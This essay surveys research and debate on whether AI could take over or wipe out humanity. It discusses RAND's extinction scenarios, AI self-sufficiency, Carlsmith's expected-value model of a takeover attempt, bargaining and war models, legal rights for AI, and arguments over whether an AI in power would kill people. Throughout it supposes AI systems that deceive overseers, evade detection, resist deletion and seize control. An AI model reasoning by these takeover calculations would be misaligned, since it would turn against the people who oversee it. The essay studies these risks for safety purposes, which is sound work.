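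The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, which quotes the RAND report at length, lists three ways AI could cause a nuclear war. A government could give it a role in launch decisions, as the president does with Colossus. It could deceive the people who make those decisions, using false technical data or propaganda about an enemy. Or it could break into the control systems. The RAND analysts found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

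Their finding depends on the size of today's arsenals. The Debrief quotes another RAND analyst, Edward Geist, who says that extinction would take more and bigger bombs, but that a country could apparently build enough if it really wanted to. An AI that ran a country's industry might be able to do the same.

Disease came closer to refuting the hypothesis. Suppose that a disease infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them. The number of survivors would be

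8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million. But even if one in 10,000 people survived, scattered at random, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, and they would need to find others before they could rebuild much.

A disease also has to reach people before it can kill them. If it infects a share r of a population N and kills a share f of those it infects, the number of survivors is

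N × (1 − r × f)

If an engineered disease killed everyone it infected but one person in a thousand avoided infection, 8 million people would survive. Vermeer believes that such a disease could probably kill nearly everyone infected, so he treats isolation as the main obstacle to extinction. Communities would cut themselves off once they saw the disease spreading, and the AI would have to reach them another way. The RAND analysts could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely route to extinction, and they did not rule it out.

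Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a quantity smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it adds that AI's role is unclear.

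Living all over the planet protects people from bombs and infections, but not from a change in the global climate. To cause such a change deliberately, an attacker would have to run an enormous industrial programme and hide its purpose from every government that might stop it. An AI has no obvious advantage over a large company in running the necessary chemical plants, although it might be better at hiding what they were for.

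An attacker might also combine several methods, so no single one had to reach everybody. The RAND analysts accept this and add that a small population in a collapsed society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A few thousand people could therefore restore the species only if they were lucky for many generations.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve disease surveillance and fund AI safety research. These measures make sense whatever one thinks of AI. But his case against a halt depends on how likely an attack is, and the study excludes by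 design the question of whether an AI would attempt one.

### Whether all four requirements are necessary

The RAND analysts conclude that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
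4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, since developers are already making systems more autonomous and have seen some scheme and deceive.

An AI seems to need extinction as a goal only while people can still defend themselves, since it would be unlikely to overcome governments, doctors and communities in hiding by accident. But people have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms, and an AI whose industry already covered most of the planet could do the same to people without making their deaths a goal.

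It is hard to see how an AI could kill everyone without some control of physical systems, but companies might give it that control, so it would not have to seize it in an attack. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

The more control an AI has over machines, the less it needs to persuade people or hide from them. A program with no robots has to get people to do its physical work, and it has to hide because they could switch it off. Colossus announces its demands to the world because nobody can reach it inside its mountain.

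The RAND analysts list the ability to survive without people as a requirement because an AI would have to hunt for isolated communities after the power stations had lost their staff. That reason does not apply to heating the planet, because greenhouse gases would stay in the air for centuries after every machine had stopped. For this scenario, The Sociable lists only large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction as minimum capabilities. An AI that was indifferent to its own future might therefore need only three of RAND's four requirements to cause extinction.

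### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the places they want to rule. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about one in 8,000. The country then surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI would likewise need to kill very few people to take control, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

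The Observatory also sees no reason an advanced AI should limit itself to the three methods RAND studied, or rely mainly on force. It might manipulate news and social media to keep people from resisting, or steal money to hire them.

The Dutch example makes control look easier than it was. German troops had been fighting their way into the country for four days, and the bombing was so effective because an army stood ready to occupy whatever surrendered. An AI would need a substitute for that army. The example is also too hopeful in one way, because Allied armies freed the Netherlands five years later and nobody could free a conquered planet.

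One reader complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that might kill everyone. The reply was that control makes killing much easier, and that an AI in control would be in "no hurry" because it might have billions of years to carry out its plans.

That reply deals with several of RAND's obstacles. An AI that ruled the world would not have to hide, it could order people to build the robots that would replace them, and it could spend centuries looking for isolated communities. But the AI would first have to gain control of people, and one surrender to a human army is weak evidence that this would be easy. The RAND study did not test whether an AI could take control either, so it should give little comfort to anyone who already expects a takeover.

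### Why killing everyone might be suicide

An AI could take its time only if its computers kept running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, raises this problem in reply to Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second". The group answers that both sides can lose a conflict. No AI is self-sufficient yet, so if everyone died today, the AI would soon stop running.

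An AI's chips would be especially hard to replace. AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Only a few companies, spread across the world, can handle each stage of making the most advanced ones. Their engineers learn much of the work from one another and never write it down, so other companies have struggled to copy it.

AI Impacts argues that an AI trying to work out the necessary skills for itself could not be confident of success without practice, and that if it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Better robots would help, but they would not supply the skills, just as most people have hands that could do a chip engineer's job but don't know how to do it.

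The AI could practise making chips or running its own electricity grid before it attacked, but people might notice. AI Impacts thinks this would be much easier to spot than an AI lying about its aims. The AI also could not easily force or persuade the existing engineers to work for it until it had learned their skills, because it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries. That would be much harder to get than the help of a few people it had picked.

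An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. An AI could still destroy itself along with humanity, as in a murder-suicide. AI Impacts considers this worth worrying about, though less so than an AI that kills to gain power.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and thought it was interesting to ask how many. But he complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious ways to make it easier.

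Others replied on the forum LessWrong, where the AI Impacts post was copied as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent of people, and would hardly overlook such an obvious problem. This may well be true, but it concedes a good deal to AI Impacts, because the AI would need a long period of preparation before the sudden deaths, and people could use that time to notice and respond.

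A second reader doubted that any human know-how would be beyond a future AI, provided the AI knew that the know-how had once existed and could see and handle things at least as well as people do. Even so, this reader expected that keeping some people around, possibly for generations, would take an ambitious AI the fewest resources and the least time.

Another worried that a much weaker AI might seize computers, communications and power supplies without thinking about the consequences, and do terrible damage. Later it would need repairs, and nobody would be left to make them. Čapek's Robots make much the same mistake. Under the AI Impacts argument, an AI has a reason to spare people, but only if it understands how much it depends on them.

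### Outlasting the power grid

In another online discussion, Byrnes described how an AI might survive with very little hardware. In his scenario, everyone has suddenly died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another.

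Solar panels can work for thirty years, and Byrnes expects chips to last for decades if the AI keeps them clean and cool. Learning to make new chips would take the AI a long time, but it would have no competitors and no deadline. Byrnes adds that its factories could be much simpler than existing ones. Manufacturers chose today's methods to keep costs down, whereas an AI could fill huge warehouses with slower machines that are far easier to build.

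His opponent had expected the power supply to fail within two weeks, shutting down the AI. The opponent thought that in most takeovers that happened before AI had automated the economy, AI systems would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. But the opponent accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, slowly and painfully.

A rough calculation suggests that Byrnes is right about the chips. If a chip lasts L years in use, and an AI has N of them but runs only n at a time, its supply lasts for

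L × N / n years

If each chip lasts six years, ten million chips could keep 100,000 in use for 600 years. The real figure would be lower, because stored chips also deteriorate and other parts of a computer fail. Still, an AI that had just killed everyone would have far more urgent problems than a shortage of chips, starting with its electricity supply.

The thought experiment makes two large assumptions. The first is that a single chip could run an AI of von Neumann's ability, although today's leading models run on many chips working together. The second is that two robots could build a third out of scrap.

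### Robots and chip factories in 2026

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes full self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI. To reach it, AI systems must be able to increase their numbers as well as survive. They would have to run the mines, factories and power stations they depend on, as well as the robots that work in them. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI could plausibly reach this milestone within five to ten years.

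In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (June 2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

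Companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots by then, though Cotra concedes these were not very useful. She suspects the robots mainly lacked the intelligence to use their bodies well. If so, progress in AI could make existing robots much more useful.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also far from good enough. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because they lack the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control. They also wear out, and a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use to a business. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Six years earlier, Lee had written that sidewalk delivery robots from a company called Starship seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown, but they are still not everywhere.

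Even if production grew fast, building a large number of robots would take time. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a really good prototype to that many cheap, easily repaired robots. *AI 2027* imagines production of a million robots a month at the end of 2028, about 300 times the rate for that year in this example.

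Chip-making depends more on what workers know than on how many there are. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra expects AI to acquire this knowledge because it would be profitable. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can easily supply, so they have a strong reason to train AI on the jobs that limit production. Future systems may also learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee is less sure that automation would be profitable. He assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, and that people remain largely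 because they can repair the machines.

If Cotra is right, one of AI Impacts' answers becomes much weaker. People would probably notice an AI secretly practising chipmaking, but they would see nothing suspicious in a chip factory that its owners had automated for profit.

Lee expects businesses to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and keep people for the rest. Somebody would still have to crawl under a floor to connect a cable, or go to a particular mine in Chile when a machine there got stuck. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might get around this without relying on robots, by designing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, and she finds it hard to be confident that the chance of this is very low. Lee concedes that enough clever AI would probably find a solution, but says it might take decades.

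Cotra and Lee come closer to agreeing about the present. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain current AI systems, and Lee accepts this. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole process and track how the number changes, because it matters well before it reaches zero. If an AI needed ten million workers, that need would give it a reason to spare only about one person in 800, or somewhat more counting the people who feed and look after them. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find some who would willingly change sides.

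## The view that incentives decide between war and trade

An AI that needed ten million workers would have a reason to spare them, but it would have other things to weigh before it attacked anyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the requirements for a rational takeover attempt into three groups:

- The structure of the AI's agency. It must make plans, act on them, stick to them, and include takeover among the plans it considers. People often fail to stick to their plans, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day.
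- The content of its goals. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to take power and then use it.
- The balance of its incentives. By its own standards, trying to take over must look better than anything else it could do.

Carlsmith expects companies to build the necessary agency on purpose, because anyone who wants an AI to run a business wants it to plan ahead. For the same reason they will want it to care about results, though he is less sure that it would care about the distant future. Whether such an AI attacks then depends on its incentives. If it goes by expected value, it will try to take over when

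p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the chance of success. S is the value to the AI of a successful takeover, less anything it dislikes about the methods, such as lying or killing. F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of the AI's best peaceful option. Rearranging gives the chance of success that it would need:

p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth nothing. If its best peaceful option is worth 20, it will attack when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If that option is worth 80, the chance must be above 80 per cent, and if failure is also worth −100, perhaps because people would replace the AI with one that has opposite goals, it must be above 90 per cent. People can therefore make an attack irrational without changing what the AI ultimately wants, either by lowering its chance of winning or by improving its peaceful options.

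Worse consequences for failure or a better alternative to takeover would do little to deter an AI that is almost certain to win. It can ignore the consequences of failure, and a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative is enough. Carlsmith thinks the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky depend heavily on this near-certainty. Scruples also matter less to a very powerful AI, because it has so many routes to power that one of them may avoid whatever it dislikes. If the only route required hacking and lying, even a rough aversion to both might stop it.

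Most conflicts of interest never become violent. One reader made this point to Carlsmith, saying that he shares his values with almost nobody on Earth, yet the rest of the world has never tried to disempower him by force. But the comparison understates the risk from AI, because people who wanted to rob him would face the police, and an AI that had defeated everyone would not.

### Why enemies usually settle

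The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), asks whether a conflict between people and AI would also end peacefully. He uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, two sides dispute something they could divide, such as land or computing power. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys some of it. Both sides would therefore do better to agree on a division that reflects their chances of winning.

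In a simple version, the AI wins a war with probability p, and war costs the AI a and humans h, measured as shares of the whole. The AI can expect p − a from fighting and humans can expect 1 − p − h. Both therefore prefer peace if the AI's share x lies in the range

p − a ≤ x ≤ p + h

If the AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total at stake by fighting, the AI can expect 0.5 of the total from war and humans can expect 0.3. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. Such a range exists whenever war destroys value, however much the two sides dislike each other.

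Under this model, the weaker side may not get enough to live on. If the AI had a 0.99 probability of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of 1 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, it would accept no less than 98 per cent, leaving humanity with at most 2 per cent. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems about as powerful as humans for a related reason. A far more powerful AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, so it would have little reason to bargain, just as people have little reason to bargain with an anthill.

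The systems would also have to act together. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes against their employers, then pooling money, protecting one another and eventually collecting taxes. Even without a state of their own, they could fight a civil war inside an existing country. He thinks they would have a strong motive to fight if people kept them as slaves.

### Why they might fight anyway

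A bargain requires the two sides to agree roughly on who would win. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, but the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.8 and people put it at 0.4. The AI will accept no less than 0.7 and people will offer no more than 0.5, so there is no deal. Bargaining fails in this way whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by more than the combined cost of war.

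Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons don't affect software, and it is hard to guess which weapons would. People can't easily read an AI's plans. Some people may assume that machines will always be docile and put the human chance of victory at 100 per cent, so they would see no reason to bargain. This uncertainty also makes bluffing easier.

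Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone does not cause war, since both sides might be equally unsure. Both might also be pessimistic, which would make a settlement easier. His argument depends on people and AI erring in opposite directions, which he thinks is likely because they may analyse the same evidence very differently.

They could also fight even if they agreed about their chances of winning, if those chances were about to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.95. From then on it will accept no less than 0.85, so humans can expect at most 0.15 by waiting, compared with 0.3 by fighting now. The AI might promise to remain generous, but nobody could enforce the promise once it was stronger.

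The AI could try to make up for this with a better offer today. Suppose the two sides renew their bargain every year, and the damage from a war is permanent. The AI offers humans everything in the first year, and they get 0.15 in each year after that. Over five years the offer is worth 1.6 to them and fighting 1.5, so they should accept. Over six years the offer is worth 1.75 and fighting 1.8, so if people look at least six years ahead, nothing the AI can hand over today is enough.

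In this case the humans start the war, as they do in "The Second Renaissance", where governments bomb a machine country that is outgrowing them. An AI that saw the attack coming might strike first. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming stronger. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. He worries more about AI because new abilities can appear suddenly and AI systems might improve themselves.

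Some of the things in dispute would change the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself, it will be stronger in the next dispute, and if the AI accepts an off switch, it will be weaker. There is no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement makes the AI somewhat more powerful.

Goldstein also asks whether a war would stop short of total destruction. In his model, each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by choosing limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

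Human enemies sometimes limit a war by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Humans and an AI might have few equivalent targets to spare. The AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities, where bombing them would kill thousands of people.

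Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could at least be about a border. He also suggests that people publish a "price list" matching each human city to a group of computers they would destroy in return. A territory might well help limit a war, but it would also give AI systems the safe headquarters that, in Karnofsky's account, they would otherwise have to acquire in secret. Goldstein's other proposals, such as measuring AI's abilities better and limiting how fast they grow, do not have this drawback.

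### Property and contracts for AI

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law so that peace pays better. Under present law an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI has somewhat different goals from its own will want to replace it, and the AI will have reason to resist. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

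| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to delete it.

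Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. It transfers something from people to the AI, so people have a reason to withdraw it later, and the AI knows this. It also works only for certain payoffs. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can both persuade the AI to obey and leave people better off than if they had left it alone.

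"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies can. An AI might then agree to design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce that contract, and the exchange would leave both sides better off. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if either side broke it, no court would survive to enforce it.

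In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. An attack is worth at most 5,000 and ends all further trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, so a trading relationship that lasts at least that long is worth more than a successful attack.

This leaves out the fact that people, and perhaps AI systems, value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each side values the next exchange at a fraction d of the present one, an endless series is worth

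3 / (1 − d)

which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even trading for ever is worth only 3,000. If people and AI systems made millions of exchanges a day, each would come so soon after the last that d could easily be high enough. Mistrust is harder to deal with. If there is a one in 1,000 chance at each exchange that the other side will attack and end the relationship, the expected value of trading is again about 3,000, and attacking at once pays better.

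Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, war and peace are both stable outcomes. If one side expects the other to attack, it expects 1,000 from attacking and nothing from trading, so fear alone can start a war. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and think granting AI systems legal rights would help by showing them that people intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade did not prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914. In all these cases, both sides were human, so neither could expect to replace the other's workers with something cheaper.

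Rights might also let AI systems take over without a war. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and it grows by 20 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. They would own half of the world's wealth in about thirty years. People would get richer every year and may have agreed to every sale. The reader who replied to Carlsmith would not much mind this outcome, but people could still lose their say over the future.

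Salib and Goldstein accept that wealth could make a dangerous AI more dangerous. They would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets from regulators, and would fine them heavily for building up weapons or political influence. These rules can work only while human courts can enforce them, so the proposal is meant for AI systems strong enough to threaten people but too weak to be sure of winning. They think granting or refusing rights to a much stronger AI would make no difference.

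### Stealing, taxing and buying on credit

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that incentives could restrain even an AI that no court or army can control. His example is a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. He starts with the easy case, in which people can still punish the AI, then removes their advantages one at a time.

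The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, people can accept the loss or punish the AI, which includes taking the zinc back.

| AI | People | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | Do nothing | E | Their best outcome |
| Steals | Do nothing | S | −H |
| Steals | Punish | −P | −C |

The AI gets S from unpunished theft, E from trade and −P from punished theft, where S > E > −P. People will punish theft only if they lose less by punishing it (C) than they lose from the theft itself (H). If C < H, the AI expects punishment and trades; otherwise it steals. An AI can therefore be honest without good values, as long as people find it worthwhile to enforce the law.

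Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AI systems control the neighbouring territories. People who lose everything can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI now has a reason to take only some of the zinc. Let T be what it gets each year by taking a moderate amount, and s what it gets each year after it has stolen everything and people have left. If δ is the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's, it will hold back as long as

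δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI can either take 50 units of wealth from people every year forever, or seize 100 units once and get nothing afterwards. It will hold back if it values next year's gain at more than half of this year's. This incentive protects people less when their wealth is hard to move. Skilled workers can leave with most of what they have, but farmers and miners have to abandon their land.

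People may also have nowhere to go, because one AI has defeated the others or the AIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson argues that even this monopolist would restrain itself. It in effect owns everything people will ever produce, so it loses if they stop working hard, as people do when they expect to lose everything. The formula is the same, except that T is now a tax. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting interest in a country has reason to leave people enough to keep producing.

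Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that giving AI short-term goals to make it safer might make a powerful AI more destructive. He also argues that a patient slave owner would provide food, education and medical care if these increased output. People would survive under such an AI, but it would already have taken over, and they would have only as much freedom as it found profitable.

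In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no interest in what happens to them later. It would steal any large stock of zinc that it found. But people move first, and they can produce only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more must pay in advance, and people then make the zinc because it would otherwise take what they have. It will pay if

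β ≥ I / E

where β is the value it places on a delayed delivery relative to an immediate one, I is what it gets by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and E is what the zinc is worth to it after paying. If I is 60 and E is 100, it will buy on credit if β is at least 0.6. If β is lower, it leaves people alone and they remain poor.

Thompson concludes that three conditions must hold together for the worst outcome: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. His credit case shows that these conditions are not sufficient. People in that case can neither punish the AI nor flee, yet even a short-sighted AI (one with a low β) ignores them instead of robbing them. This result depends on his assumption that people living at subsistence have nothing worth stealing. That is plausible if the AI wants refined zinc, but it might also want the land they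 live on.

### Whether people are worth keeping

The three conditions are also not clearly necessary, because Thompson's model doesn't let any AI remove people and use their land for something more productive. After an AI robs people in the model, it can only collect whatever they go on producing.

Suppose again that the AI can tax people 50 a year or seize 100 at once, but that after the seizure, machines on the same land would yield 60 a year. However patient the AI is, it gets more by replacing people, both now and in every later year. In Thompson's formula, s rises from 0 to 60, which is more than T. He assumes that this can't happen, because he counts only what impoverished people would produce. He therefore assumes, without saying so, that living people yield more for the AI than anything that could replace them.

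Patience may even make matters worse. Suppose the machines cost 200 to build, so that an AI that replaces people loses 100 in the first year and gains 60 a year after that. An AI with δ below 0.5 would rob people at once, and one with δ between 0.5 and about 0.94 would tax them. Above about 0.94, it would replace them, because it would value the later years enough to pay for the machines. In that case, Thompson's argument that AI will be patient is a reason to worry.

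The usual reply to such fears is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays Betty, an accountant who works more slowly, $300 to do it. Likewise, an AI with the goal of finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if its robots could do that better, because controlling the robots would use chips that could be searching for primes.

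Comparative advantage shows that Alice does better by hiring Betty than by doing the work herself, but not that hiring Betty is better for Alice than taking Betty's house and renting it out would be, if she could. Alice does not consider taking the house because the law forbids it and because she presumably thinks it would be wrong.

According to Salib and Goldstein, whether the principle would keep protecting people depends on what the AI is short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by hiring them and paying in something else. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would save some by doing the work itself. They conclude that such an AI would want to seize the world's power supply "and let humans starve in the dark".

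A rough estimate shows how strong this motive could become. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland for each person. Solar panels covering that plot, at an average of only 5 watts per square metre, would produce about 10 kilowatts, enough for a dozen of the chips that *AI 2027* imagines. The AI would gain from using the plot to feed a person only if that person were worth more to it than a dozen chips. But the AI would have to make the panels first, and it could put them in deserts before it needed farmland. Land would probably become scarce only after its industry had grown very large.

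Salib and Goldstein hope that a more capable AI would be less likely to run short of energy, since it might build fusion reactors. That could remove the conflict for a while. But an AI with unlimited aims would keep expanding until it ran short of something else, and people also need space and a tolerable climate.

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in "We Don't Trade with Ants" that the main obstacle is that people and ants can't communicate. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning hard-to-reach places, if people could explain the job and agree on what the ants would get in return. AI systems can already talk to people. Grace is right that being weaker or less intelligent does not by itself rule out trade, but people would have to offer AI something worth more than their upkeep. A talking horse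 could have offered to plough for less than a tractor cost, but a farmer might still have wanted its pasture for crops.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to rob them, and that if its industry harmed them, they might pay it to stop. But people cannot pay an AI that wants nothing they have. Payment would work only if the AI still lacked something that people could supply more cheaply than it could.

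Thompson treats humanity as a single producer, although trade would directly protect only the workers the AI needed. Those workers might refuse to work unless their families and countries were safe, which would protect many more people as long as the workers were hard to replace.

Trade therefore protects people while AI depends on them, but protects them less as machines take over their work. If people can see that change coming, they are like the declining side in Goldstein's model, which has more to gain from fighting now than later. The AI has a reason to keep trading peacefully until it no longer needs people.

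## Whether an AI in power would kill people

An AI that no longer needs people has lost one reason to spare them, but it still needs a reason to kill them. Suppose that AI systems have taken over and people cannot take power back. Researchers give four reasons why people might then die, or might have died already:

- **Resources.** People's bodies, or the land and sunlight they use, could serve the AI's aims (though not as the batteries of *The Matrix*).
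- **Rivalry.** People could resist, or build another AI to compete with the one in power.
- **Side effects.** Very fast industrial growth could make the Earth unfit for people without anyone intending it.
- **Victory.** Killing people could be part of how the AI wins in the first place.

### An AI that does not care either way

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He starts with Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Plants and animals store energy, and an AI that burned them could think and build a little faster. Soares recalls, but has not checked, that a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area.

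That is roughly right for land, but the total is small. All life on Earth holds something like 2 × 10^22 joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares replies that an indifferent AI can use both, and will burn the forests as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Using the Sun could also kill everyone, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

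Soares also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first even if people are not. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them all forever while they tried to escape its notice. Carl Shulman, who took part in the discussion of the post, thinks that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

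Soares accepts that an AI would spare people if it liked them. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them. But he thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

### One part in a billion

Paul Christiano, who once led an alignment team at OpenAI, complained in a reply to Soares that Soares had not asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources available to it.

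The gain is so small because he is imagining an AI that can spread to other stars and galaxies. Sparing people would cost it some time, since it would have to build more slowly or more carefully on Earth. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The universe is expanding, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. If the reachable part shrinks by a fraction λ each year, a delay of t years costs

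λ × t

of everything the AI could have had. With λ at about one part in five billion, a month costs one part in 60 billion. Burning the forests, or removing the last small risk of a human revolt, would make even less difference.

If sparing people would take only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, a very weak preference could be enough to make it do so. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano points out that people spend far more than this on protecting the environment, respecting gods that most of them don't believe in, and avoiding the deaths of strangers they hardly care about. An AI that cared about people even this little would let them live. But a slight dislike of people could lead it to kill them.

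He also gives stranger reasons for mercy. An AI that believed it had won might be inside a simulation, run by somebody who planned to reward it for treating the losers kindly. Or it might show mercy because it expects distant civilisations that reason as it does to be kind in return. Soares says the second idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

Christiano nevertheless puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. He thinks an AI that killed people for their resources out of pure indifference is possible, but less likely than any of three other causes:

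1. Several powerful AI systems fight one another. He considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
2. A fairly weak AI kills many people while taking over. It might carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to make itself safe from them in any other way.
3. The AI wants something other than the most resources in the long run. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to wait a month, or simply dislike people.

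### Why haste is more dangerous than the value of atoms

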